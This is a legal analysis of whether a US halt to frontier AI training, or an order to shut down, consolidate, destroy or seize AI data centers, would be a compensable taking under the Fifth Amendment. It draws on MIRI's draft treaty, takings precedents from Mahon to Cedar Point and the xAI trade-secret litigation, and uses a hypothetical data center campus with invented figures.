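# Takings claims if the United States halts frontier AI training or idles AI data centers

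## What a halt could order and what the Constitution requires

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Owners have invoked it over flooded land, coal mines, warehouses and the outer walls of apartment buildings. The United States has never ordered a halt to advanced AI development, so nobody has tested the clause against one. If the government did order a halt, the owners of AI chips, data centers and models would almost certainly ask for compensation, and courts would have to rely on earlier cases that did not involve AI.

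A halt to AI training could be lawful and still require the government to compensate the owners. It could owe them billions of dollars or nothing, depending largely on what it orders.

### Five things a halt could order

Developers train a large AI model by running a program that processes enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model. Frontier training means building the most capable models of the day. Proposals usually define it by the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running a finished model to serve users is called inference. Training and inference both run on clusters, which are groups of specialized chips wired together in a data center, and frontier training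 needs thousands of chips at once.

A halt order, meaning any law or order that stops frontier training, could take at least five forms. The two mildest appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. Its draft, which has no legal force, describes an agreement led by the United States and China. Even if the United States signed a similar agreement, Congress would probably have to pass a statute to implement it, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

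The mildest order is a training ban. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. These limits are deliberately set below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models trained above 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly 30 as of 2025. The ban would therefore end the business of training frontier models. It would not restrict inference, so companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

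The next type of order, consolidation, would move chips into monitored facilities while the owners keep title. The draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside such facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think it safe to leave smaller clusters alone because a cluster of 16 would need around two years to reach the prohibited training threshold. Owners would have 120 days to comply. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private control, once the owner had installed security and monitoring equipment. Smaller clusters over the limit might have to move into someone else's building, where the owner would use them remotely. The drafters do not consider that "overly onerous" because cloud customers already work this way. In either case, the owner could use the chips for permitted work such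 as inference, but inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would always be on site, and no chip could be moved without approval.

A shutdown order goes further and turns off the data center. In the draft, this is a fallback. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips must be turned off until they can. That could happen often in the early years, since Scher and colleagues expect current remote monitoring to contain security holes, which leaves a choice between permanent on-site inspectors and no operation at all. Slower network cables might offer an alternative. Training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables could leave a cluster fit for inference but useless for large training runs. That would preserve a paying use, which could matter a great deal to a government worried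 about compensation.

The fourth possibility is destroying the chips or deleting the weights. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a rule-breaker needed to build a dangerous system, but decided against it because they think monitoring can work. But under their withdrawal clause, a country that leaves the agreement must transfer its large clusters to approved control abroad or make them permanently inoperable. In the United States, private companies own most of those clusters. Scher and colleagues do not propose deleting existing weights. Developers have published many of them openly, and nobody can recall those copies.

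The harshest order is seizure, in which the government takes possession of a data center and operates it. The draft lets governments buy chips from willing owners but does not require them to own any. Its penalties for a country that breaks the rules include the surrender of AI hardware.

Some campaigners want to ban the construction of new data centers in the United States. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose that on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, partly because better algorithms would let existing data centers run ever more powerful models. They want an international prohibition on superintelligence instead. Claims over a construction ban would come from owners of land and half-finished buildings, while claims over a superintelligence prohibition would come mainly from the companies trying to build it.

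### The clause and the power behind it

The Takings Clause reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Just compensation normally means the property's fair market value on the day of the taking. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* describes the easy case, in which a government condemns a house to widen a road. The power to do this is called eminent domain. The Constitution does not name it, but the Supreme Court reasoned in *Kohl v. United States* (1875) that requiring payment for takings implies a power to take.

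The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes two kinds of takings case. In a direct condemnation, the government files the case and in effect admits that it owes compensation, so the dispute is mostly about how much. In an inverse condemnation, the owner sues and must prove that the government has already taken the property. The government might file a direct condemnation if it seized a data center. The other four orders would almost certainly lead to inverse condemnation suits, in which the government would deny that it had taken anything.

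The "public use" requirement would give owners little help. Courts defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as a public use, and since they have accepted urban renewal and economic development, they would be very unlikely to reject a program to prevent a catastrophe.

The companies can find more support in the purpose of the Takings Clause. In *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older statement that the clause stops government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should carry. A halt would benefit everyone, but a small number of companies and their investors would bear most of its cost. The government would predictably reply that these companies were creating the danger and should therefore bear the cost of stopping. Whether a halt is a taking depends largely on which of those descriptions a court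 accepts.

### How a regulation became a taking

For a long time the Takings Clause covered little beyond physical seizure and its close equivalents, such as a dam that flooded a farm. In 1871 the Supreme Court held that the clause did not cover "consequential injuries" from the lawful use of government power. Under that rule, only the seizure order, and perhaps destruction, would have raised a serious claim.

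That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). In 1878 the company had sold the surface of a piece of land but kept the coal underneath and the right to remove all of it. The buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink and gave up any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which banned anthracite mining that made houses, streets or public buildings sink. The Mahons, who held the land under that deed, sued to stop the company from mining beneath their house. Pennsylvania's highest court sided with them.

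The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that government could hardly function if it had to pay for every law that lowered the value of somebody's property. He thought the limit was a matter of degree and wrote, in a phrase lawyers still argue over, that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." The Kohler Act had gone too far because a coal deposit is valuable only if someone can mine it at a profit, so making mining commercially impracticable had nearly the same effect as confiscating the coal. Holmes was willing to assume that a real and pressing need lay behind the act, but that did not settle who should bear the loss, and he warned against "a shorter cut than the constitutional way of paying for the change."

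This created the regulatory taking, in which a rule leaves property with its owner but restricts its use so severely that a court treats the property as taken. Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) notes that the principle was new at the time and covered even laws that protect public health and safety. The government would describe any AI halt as a law of that kind.

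Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and a government lawyer could use almost the same argument to defend a halt. He wrote that a restriction protecting the public from a danger is not a taking, because the owner keeps the property, the state does not use it, and the restriction must end when the danger does. He also argued that the loss should be measured against the value of the whole property, not the coal alone.

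An AI company would rely on Holmes's opinion, but its claim against a training ban looks weaker than the coal company's. Coal that must stay in the ground earns nothing, while a chip that may not train a frontier model can still serve customers. A shutdown order looks much more like the Kohler Act, because idle chips earn nothing either.

Holmes never explained how far is too far, and later courts settled on three tests, which *Lingle* lists:

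- If the government makes an owner accept a permanent physical occupation of property, however small, it must pay (*Loretto*, 1982, a case about cable television equipment on apartment buildings).
- If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of a property, the government must pay unless background principles of nuisance and property law already ruled out the owner's intended use (*Lucas*, 1992).
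- In nearly all other cases a court weighs the economic loss, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action (*Penn Central*, 1978).

Lawyers call a taking under *Loretto* or *Lucas* a per se taking because the court applies a fixed rule instead of balancing the government's reasons against the owner's loss. Both rules are narrow, and courts decide most regulatory claims under *Penn Central*. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Lingle* that courts use all three tests to identify regulations that affect the owner roughly as an outright seizure would.

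### Asking for money and asking to stop the halt

The coal company in *Mahon* sought permission to keep mining rather than compensation, and it won because the Court held that the Kohler Act could not bar it from doing so. Modern law distinguishes more sharply between claims for compensation and claims to block the government's action.

In *Lingle*, the Supreme Court held that whether a law is effective has no bearing on whether it is a taking. Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations. Chevron argued that the cap was a taking because it would not help control gasoline prices, as the state intended, and the lower courts agreed after hearing economists on both sides. The Supreme Court reversed. It treated a law's effectiveness as a matter for due process, the guarantee against arbitrary government action. A takings claim concerns how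 heavily the law burdens the owner, and it presupposes that the interference is "otherwise proper." So a company that considers a halt futile, say because developers in other countries would carry on, cannot use that futility to show a taking. If it sues for compensation, it has to accept the halt as valid and argue over what it is owed.

The arguments for blocking a halt come from outside takings law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines those based on free speech, administrative law, and due process and equal protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An agency would need new authority from Congress to license AI models. Secrecy rules for AI research would be the hardest to defend in court, because judges presume that advance bans on speech are unconstitutional. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as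 training, so a statute modeled on it would face that problem however much it paid chip owners.

A company that defeats the halt on speech or administrative grounds can start training again. If it wins only a takings claim, it is compensated but the halt stays in place, because the federal court that hears most such claims generally awards money and does not issue injunctions. Supporters of a halt might accept that outcome, depending on how much the government has to pay.

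### An invented campus

An example with invented figures shows how much the five orders differ. Suppose one company owns a $10 billion data center campus, with $6 billion of chips, $2.5 billion of land and buildings, and $1.5 billion of power and cooling equipment. Training uses 40% of its computing and inference uses the rest.

| Order | What the company still has | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
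| Training ban | The whole campus, free to run inference | The use that occupied 40% of its computing |
| Consolidation | Title to everything, and permitted uses | Privacy on its own site, and free movement and sale of chips |
| Shutdown | Title and possession | All computing, for as long as the order lasts |
| Destruction | $4 billion of land, buildings and equipment, probably worth less without chips | $6 billion of chips, or the weights, or both |
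| Seizure | At most, bare title | Possession, use and income |

If chip value tracks computing, the chips used for training were worth $2.4 billion. The loss from the training ban would not equal that amount, because those chips can switch to inference. If customers are waiting for inference, the company may lose little. If every other developer also moves its idle training chips to inference in the same month, prices could fall and the loss could spread to the 60% of the campus that the ban does not cover.

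The $10 billion also covers only physical assets, not the company's customer contracts or the weights of the models it has trained there. An order to delete the weights could destroy the most valuable asset on the campus, and the $10 billion would not include that loss.

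## Which AI assets count as property, and who could sue

Anyone who sues over a halt must first show that they own something the law treats as property. They must also show that the government acted on that property, and did not just cause them a loss indirectly, through a contract or the market. Both are harder to show than usual in the AI industry, because its most valuable assets are secrets and many companies rent what they use.

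The Constitution does not define the property it protects, so courts look to state law and other existing rules to determine what a person owns. They read the word "property" broadly, and the U.S. Supreme Court has described it as a "group of rights" in a thing, including the rights to possess, use and dispose of it.

### Buildings, chips and permits

Land and buildings are property, and so is a lease until it expires. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to a tenant whose warehouse space it had taken over in wartime. Chips are also property, but the company that trains models on them often does not own them.

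Permits are a much weaker basis for a claim. A data center may need permits to build and to run gas turbines, and MIRI's draft treaty would also require government approval for mid-sized training runs. But a license that the government can revoke usually does not count as property in a claim against the government. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a gun importer sought compensation after the government revoked its permits to import semiautomatic rifles. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings cases against the United States, rejected the claim. A developer that sued over the loss of a federal training license would probably fail too, although it would still own its chips and could sue over those.

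A developer has to point to a particular asset that the halt took, rather than to its business as a whole, unless the government seizes the business and runs it. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a due process case, the Supreme Court treated a company's assets as property, but not the activity of doing business and making a profit, and training frontier models is an activity of that kind.

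### Why the weights depend on secrecy

A leading developer's most important assets are likely to be its model weights and the methods that produced them. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secret law is often their only legal protection. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only specifically defined inventions that are more than abstract ideas, which may rule out a new algorithm or model design. Most progress comes instead from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how, which a company can protect by keeping them secret.

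A developer might have trouble basing a takings claim on a patent. Musser points to a 2006 Federal Circuit ruling that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and to a 2018 Supreme Court decision that called patents "public franchises." So a developer might have a stronger constitutional claim for a method it kept secret than for one it published in a patent.

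A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because competitors do not know it. The owner must take steps to protect it and loses the property right by publishing it. A developer that has openly released its weights therefore could not claim them as a trade secret if the government ordered it to delete its own copies, and it might own little more than the files on its drives. A developer that only sells access to its model keeps the secret, but competitors can still train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, which could reduce the secret's value.

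Developers collect much of their training data from the public internet or license it from others, so they cannot claim that material as their own trade secret. They may still have a trade secret in how they select, combine and clean the data, because the standard legal definition includes a "compilation of information."

### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The leading case on trade secrets and takings concerns pesticides. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company had to register it with the federal government and supply test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data, which it guarded closely because competitors could use them. In 1978 Congress changed the registration law to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one company's data when judging a competitor's application and disclose much of the data to the public.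 Monsanto sued, and a federal trial court blocked the new provisions.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets to the extent that state law, in this case Missouri's, treats them as property. An owner can sell a secret or place it in a trust, and a bankruptcy trustee can take it over. The Court had also already protected other intangible interests, including liens and contracts. Whether the EPA's use or disclosure of the data would be a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted them:

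- **Before October 22, 1972**, the registration law did not address how the agency could use or disclose the data. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy to rely on, so there was no taking.
- **From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978**, applicants could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from publishing those data or using them for a competitor without consent. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, and breaking it could be a taking.
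- **After September 30, 1978**, the law told applicants how the EPA would use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto had a claim only if the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, Monsanto had marked them as such, the EPA's action conflicted with the guarantee, and the law's arbitration scheme did not make up Monsanto's loss.

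A halt could recreate that middle period. Suppose Congress required developers to give inspectors details of their training methods and promised confidentiality, but a later Congress published those details. The developers would have much the same claim as Monsanto. Musser suggests that legislators could reduce this risk by never promising secrecy, but scholars disagree about whether the government may require a company to give up property rights in exchange for a license.

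The EPA also argued that Congress had overridden whatever rights Missouri law gave Monsanto. The Court rejected this argument because the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality" if Congress could erase state property rights that way. So Congress could not avoid paying for existing weights by declaring in a halt statute that they were not property.

The Court still lifted Monsanto's injunction because the company could sue the United States for money under the Tucker Act.

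### Tobacco recipes and xAI's training data

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Selya thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property right and is therefore a per se taking. The other judge thought that the rule for total losses applied only to land, but found a taking under the *Penn Central* balancing test.

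If the government published a developer's weights, a court following Judge Selya's approach would largely disregard the public benefit. Under the other judge's approach, the government could argue that safety outweighed the developer's loss. The split leaves little guidance. Musser describes *Reilly* as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

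Elon Musk's company xAI has made both arguments against California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them.

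On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. A developer suing over a halt would likewise need to identify its secrets precisely enough for a court to recognize them, without revealing them.

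xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The court had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported, and Judge Bernal had paused the case in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law against xAI while the lawsuit continues, so even a win for the company might not settle the takings question.

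The Ninth Circuit has rejected a similar claim by drug manufacturers against an Oregon law on drug prices, partly because the manufacturers work in a heavily regulated industry. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to review that decision. xAI argues that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to rule out per se takings of intangible property, because a trade secret, like land, gets its value from the owner's right to exclude others. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case, according to *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026).

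### A secret that nobody may use

These cases concern disclosure, which destroys a trade secret. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that disclosure does not transfer the secret to a new owner, which makes traditional takings analysis awkward. A training ban would do a different kind of damage, because the secret would survive. Competitors would learn nothing, and the developer could keep its methods until the ban ends or use them on models below the limit.

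*Monsanto* may therefore help the government here. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure, because the value of the property right lay in exclusive access. Under a training ban, a developer would keep exclusive access to its trade secrets but lose an important use of them. The government could argue that the developer had kept what trade secret law protects.

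The developer could answer that exclusive access is valuable only if it brings a competitive advantage, and that a method for training frontier models brings none when nobody may train them. That argument has some merit for methods that work only at the largest scale. It is much weaker for the weights of a finished model, which the developer can still use to sell inference. Those weights might gain value, since no competitor could release a better model.

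An order to delete the weights would be closer to disclosure, because the developer would lose the asset itself. The claim would not fail just because the government gained nothing from the deletion. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Monsanto* that a taking depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government acquires.

Consolidation could also expose secrets if it brought foreign inspectors into a data center. The 1978 pesticide law barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A halt statute could impose a similar limit, which would protect the secrets and reduce the government's risk of claims.

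### Losing a contract because of someone else's property

A contract can be property, but government action that makes it worthless is not always a taking. The main authority is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). During the First World War, Omnia held the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. Before Allegheny delivered any, the government requisitioned its entire 1918 output of plate and told it not to fulfill Omnia's contract. Omnia sued for its lost profit.

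The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it, reasoning that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." The government's acquisition of Allegheny's steel made Omnia's contract impossible to perform, but the government did not replace Omnia as the buyer or acquire any right under the contract.

An AI developer that rents computing from a cloud company could easily go uncompensated, as Omnia did. Suppose the developer has reserved thousands of chips for five years at a price well below today's. If the government seizes the data center, the cloud company can claim compensation for its property, but the developer probably recovers nothing for the loss of its favorable contract. A lease of the building would put the developer in a better position, because a lease is an interest in the property itself. Many cloud contracts,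 however, promise only computing capacity and give the customer no right to any particular chip.

Under a training ban, the cloud company can still provide the computing, so the developer may have to keep paying for it, depending on what the contract says about changes in the law. The developer could use the chips for inference or try to resell the capacity. The developer has a more direct complaint than Omnia did, because the ban restricts its own conduct, but the government has not acquired the contract or anything under it.

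The Federal Circuit has applied *Omnia* to an entire line of business. After the September 11 attacks, Congress transferred airport security screening from private companies to a federal agency. One of those companies, Huntleigh, sought compensation for losing its airline contracts. In *Huntleigh USA Corp. v. United States* (2008), the court held that Congress had frustrated the company's business but had not taken its contracts.

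The Federal Circuit refused to apply *Omnia* in *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), where Congress had deliberately overridden apartment owners' right to pay off their mortgages early and leave a low-income housing program. A court could rule the same way on a halt statute that canceled computing contracts outright. A statute that prohibited training but left the contracts alone would be safer for the government.

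### Who has a direct claim

The government would mostly owe compensation to those whose property it acted on. The table shows where each party would probably stand.

| Possible claimant | Direct claim | Loss that is probably only consequential |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own chips, leases, weights and secret methods | Cheap computing it had reserved from others; planned profits |
| Data center owner | Land and buildings that the government seizes or shuts down | Rent lost because a tenant may no longer train |
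| Chip lessor | Chips that the government seizes, destroys or switches off | Lease payments that a weakened developer stops making |
| Lender | A lien that the government's action destroys | A borrower's default |
| Chip maker | Any of its own stock that the government takes | Canceled orders and lost future sales |
| Power supplier | Any of its own equipment that the government takes | Lower electricity sales |
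| Shareholder | Usually none, since the claim belongs to the company | A lower share price |

A direct claim lets its owner sue, but the owner must still prove a taking. A developer restricted by a training ban, for example, would still have to show that the restriction was severe enough to be a taking.

A data center owner's position depends on whether the order regulates the owner or its tenant. After September 11, the government closed the airspace over Washington to most helicopters, and a heliport there lost its business. In *Air Pegasus of D.C. v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit denied the operator compensation because the restriction applied to its customers. A landlord whose tenant is barred from training models seems to be in much the same position, unless the order also requires the landlord to shut down the building.

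Lenders have one useful precedent in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers held liens on unfinished boats for materials they had provided to a shipbuilder. When the builder defaulted, the Navy took over the boats, and the suppliers could not enforce their liens against the government. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens. A lender with a lien on seized chips could make the same argument, but a lender whose borrower merely ran out of money could not.

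Financing deals already divide these roles. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for its Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the campus from the venture for an initial four years and has guaranteed part of the property's value if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation. Under a shutdown order, the venture would have the claim for the buildings, and Meta would have the claim for its lease. Any payment Meta made under the guarantee would probably count as a consequential loss. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, told investors in its 2025 prospectus that it borrows through subsidiaries that hold chips and customer contracts and pledge them to lenders.

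Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion campus has a similar structure. A joint venture owns the $4 billion of land, buildings and power equipment. A leasing company owns the $6 billion of chips and has borrowed $4.5 billion against them. An AI developer rents the whole campus. If the government destroys the chips, the leasing company has a direct claim for them, and its lender would normally collect first from any award. If the government only bans training, the owners lose nothing as long as the developer keeps paying rent.

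But the developer might depend on investors who were paying for the next frontier model. If those investors withdrew and the developer went bankrupt, the joint venture and the leasing company would lose their tenant. If other developers were giving up computing capacity at the same time, the chips might no longer be worth the $4.5 billion owed to the lender. Those losses could exceed the developer's own, and under *Omnia* and *Air Pegasus* the government would probably owe nothing for them.

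## Seizing a data center compared with ordering it to stop

An owner can most reliably prove a taking by showing that the government physically took the property, because a per se rule then applies. An owner who only had to leave property idle has a much harder case, even if both lose the same amount of money.

### Cable boxes, raisins and union organizers

The leading case on physical takings is *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). New York required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings, generally for a single payment of $1. Jean Loretto bought an apartment building in Manhattan and found a few metal boxes and a cable less than half an inch thick running along the roof. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking no matter how much the public benefits or how little space it uses, though the amount of space affects how much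 the government owes.

Under the Court's ruling, a state could still impose ordinary building rules, such as requiring landlords to install mailboxes, smoke detectors and fire extinguishers. In a footnote, the Court suggested that a law requiring landlords to supply and own the cable equipment might raise a different question, since they would then control its placement and use.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the rule to movable goods, which would include chips. Under a federal program meant to keep raisin prices up, growers had to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one season and 30% in the next, with no guarantee of payment. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused, the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the demand for raisins was a per se taking,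 even though growers were entitled to a share of any profit the government made by selling the raisins.

The government pointed out that it could have limited how many raisins growers sold, with much the same effect on their income. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that such a limit might not be a taking, but held that the government must pay for goods it takes. The same distinction separates a training ban, which limits how owners use their chips, from an order to hand the chips over.

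*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule again. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a per se taking because it took away the owners' right to keep outsiders off their land, even though the organizers' visits were intermittent and they left nothing behind. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that courts should apply the *Penn Central* balancing test to a rule on temporary access.

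The majority set limits that would matter a great deal in a halt. Officials do not take property by committing an isolated trespass, or by making an entry that property law has long allowed, such as one to avert an imminent disaster or carry out a lawful search. The government may also demand access in return for a permit, license or registration if the access serves the purpose of the permit and is roughly proportionate to the effects of the activity. Roberts wrote that health and safety inspections would generally meet this test.

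### What the government paid for in wartime

A requisition is the government's compulsory acquisition of property, its output or its use. The government made many requisitions during the two world wars, and the Supreme Court often required it to pay even when it had never taken title.

In December 1917 the government requisitioned all the electricity that a power company at Niagara Falls could produce. The International Paper Company had a mill there and a right to draw water from the power company's canal. The power company cut off the water to generate more electricity for war industries, and the mill stood idle for most of 1918. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court found a taking even though no official had entered the mill, because the company owned a right to use the water and the government had diverted all of it to someone else.

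A data center could lose its electricity in the same way. If the government requisitioned a power plant's output and sent it to weapons factories, a data center that owned a right to the power itself could rely on *International Paper*. A data center that had only a supply contract would probably recover nothing, like Omnia, the steel buyer whose supplier's output the government requisitioned.

The Second World War cases involved more direct control. In *General Motors*, the government had to compensate the company for occupying its Chicago warehouse, even though it did so for only part of the remaining lease. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a family's laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The business had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government owed something for the lost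 customers as well as for the building and machines. A developer could make a similar claim for its inference customers if the government seized and operated its data center, but not if the government merely switched it off.

A court can find that the government has taken possession of a business even if the government changes little about how it runs. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to avert a nationwide strike. The owners' managers stayed and ran the mines as government agents, under the American flag and signs saying the mines were United States property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking. The company had asked for its whole operating loss during the seizure, but recovered only the part caused by a wage increase the government had ordered.

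### The gold mines

The closest Supreme Court precedent for idling a data center concerns gold mining. Early in 1941, American defense planners faced a shortage of copper and similar metals, and of the machinery to mine them. They gave gold mines the lowest priority for new equipment, and by March 1942 those mines were operating with only the equipment they already had. Copper mines then began to run short of skilled workers because of the draft and better wages elsewhere. Gold mines had the only large reserve of such workers.

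On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, the agency that controlled industrial supplies, issued Limitation Order L-208. Nonessential gold mines had to stop all development work within seven days and cease everything except basic maintenance within 60 days. A willful violation was a crime. Small mines were exempt, and other owners could ask for exceptions. The board never entered the mines or made anyone sell equipment. In November it barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission, and the next August it relaxed that rule for sales to buyers with wartime priority. It revoked the order on June 30, 1945, after the mines had been closed for about two and a half years.

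The owners sued for the loss of their right to mine gold during that time, and six companies won at first in the Court of Claims, in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). The court found that the order was arbitrary and that the board's main aim had been to push miners into other mines, rather than to save materials as the order stated. It rejected the claims of three other companies because they could not show that they could have kept operating without the order. A developer that was already short of electricity or chips when a halt began might lose part of its claim for the same reason.

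The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million if the six companies prevailed. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harold Burton first noted that the government "did not occupy, use, or in any manner take physical possession" of the mines or their equipment. He found the order reasonable because saving equipment and freeing miners for more essential work were proper aims, and the board had considered the matter carefully. The number of gold miners who moved to copper and similar mines was disappointingly small, but that did not make the order a taking. The board also had not forced anyone into copper mining. Burton concluded that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation and that the government owed them nothing.

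Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, pointing out that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms made a lawful, productive industry shut down at severe cost. He reasoned that the owners had lost all beneficial use of their mines, since nobody could seriously suggest using a gold mine for anything else, and that the government had everything it wanted from the mines, which was their "complete immobilization" and the release of the miners. Harlan saw no practical difference between that and a temporary seizure, and he thought compensation should not depend on whether officials had taken "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag."

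An AI company facing a shutdown order would quote Harlan at length. It would have a good point about *Pewee Coal*, where the flag was much of the difference between a seizure and an order. But his argument that the government got all it wanted could prove too much, because the government usually bans a product to stop people from making it, and so gets all it wants whenever they obey. Harlan's stronger point was that the owners had no other use for their property. That would apply to a data center with no power, but not to one that can still run inference.

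Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented for a different reason. In 1952 Congress had passed a special act allowing the mine owners to sue after the deadline. The majority thought the act only lifted the deadline. Frankfurter thought it might also have promised payment, and he wanted the Court of Claims to settle that before any court decided the constitutional question. Members of Congress had been introducing bills to help the owners since 1943. If a future Congress wants to compensate AI companies for a shutdown, it would need to say so plainly in the statute.

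The amount the government owes could depend on whether it takes possession of the data center. Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion campus would rent for $3 billion a year. If the government seized the campus and ran it for a year, it would owe roughly that rent. If the government instead ordered the campus to shut down for that year, it could argue from *Central Eureka* that it owed nothing, even though the company would lose the same income and its chips would go out of date just as fast.

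### Whether the ruling depends on war

L-208 was a wartime order, and Burton wrote in the opinion that war makes demands that would otherwise be intolerable. He added that temporary economic restrictions are insignificant compared with the lives and freedom that war takes without compensation. A company would argue that this reasoning does not apply to a peacetime halt. On its view, a mine owner who loses two years of profit while millions of people are in uniform is sharing a general burden, but an AI company idled in peacetime would be bearing a burden that others do not share.

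Even Harlan accepted that courts should be slow to award compensation for wartime rules under total mobilization, because such rules affect nearly everyone to some degree. He thought L-208 was different because it singled out one industry. A court persuaded by his view would probably find it even more convincing in peacetime.

The government could reply that the absence of physical possession, the fact Burton put first, has nothing to do with war. The Supreme Court has also used *Central Eureka* in peacetime. In *Penn Central*, a dispute over an office tower above a New York railroad station, it quoted the case for the principle that takings cases depend on their particular circumstances. The government could also say it has a better reason for a halt than the board had for L-208, because nobody thought gold mining was dangerous to the public.

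The government's argument about possession seems right, since a court would be unlikely to call a shutdown order a seizure just because the country was at peace. But Burton relied heavily on the war to explain why the owners should bear the whole loss. In peacetime, a court might well examine the owners' losses more closely. *Central Eureka* was also decided before *Lucas*, so it cannot settle whether a shutdown order would be a taking under the *Lucas* rule on the loss of all beneficial use.

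### Moving the chips

Two of the five halt orders are easy to classify. Seizing the campus would be a per se taking, while a training ban would leave the company in possession of all its property. A shutdown order is the data center equivalent of L-208, at least as long as officials stay outside. Consolidation and destruction are harder to classify because they interfere with the company's possession, even though the government may never use the property.

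Suppose the company also keeps some chips in a small building across town, and a consolidation order makes it move them into an approved facility that somebody else runs. The company would argue that it had lost possession, one of the basic rights of ownership, because it could no longer touch the chips, repair them itself or remove them. In *Horne*, the Court found a taking even though the growers kept an interest in their raisins, so this order might also be a taking even though the company keeps title and remote access.

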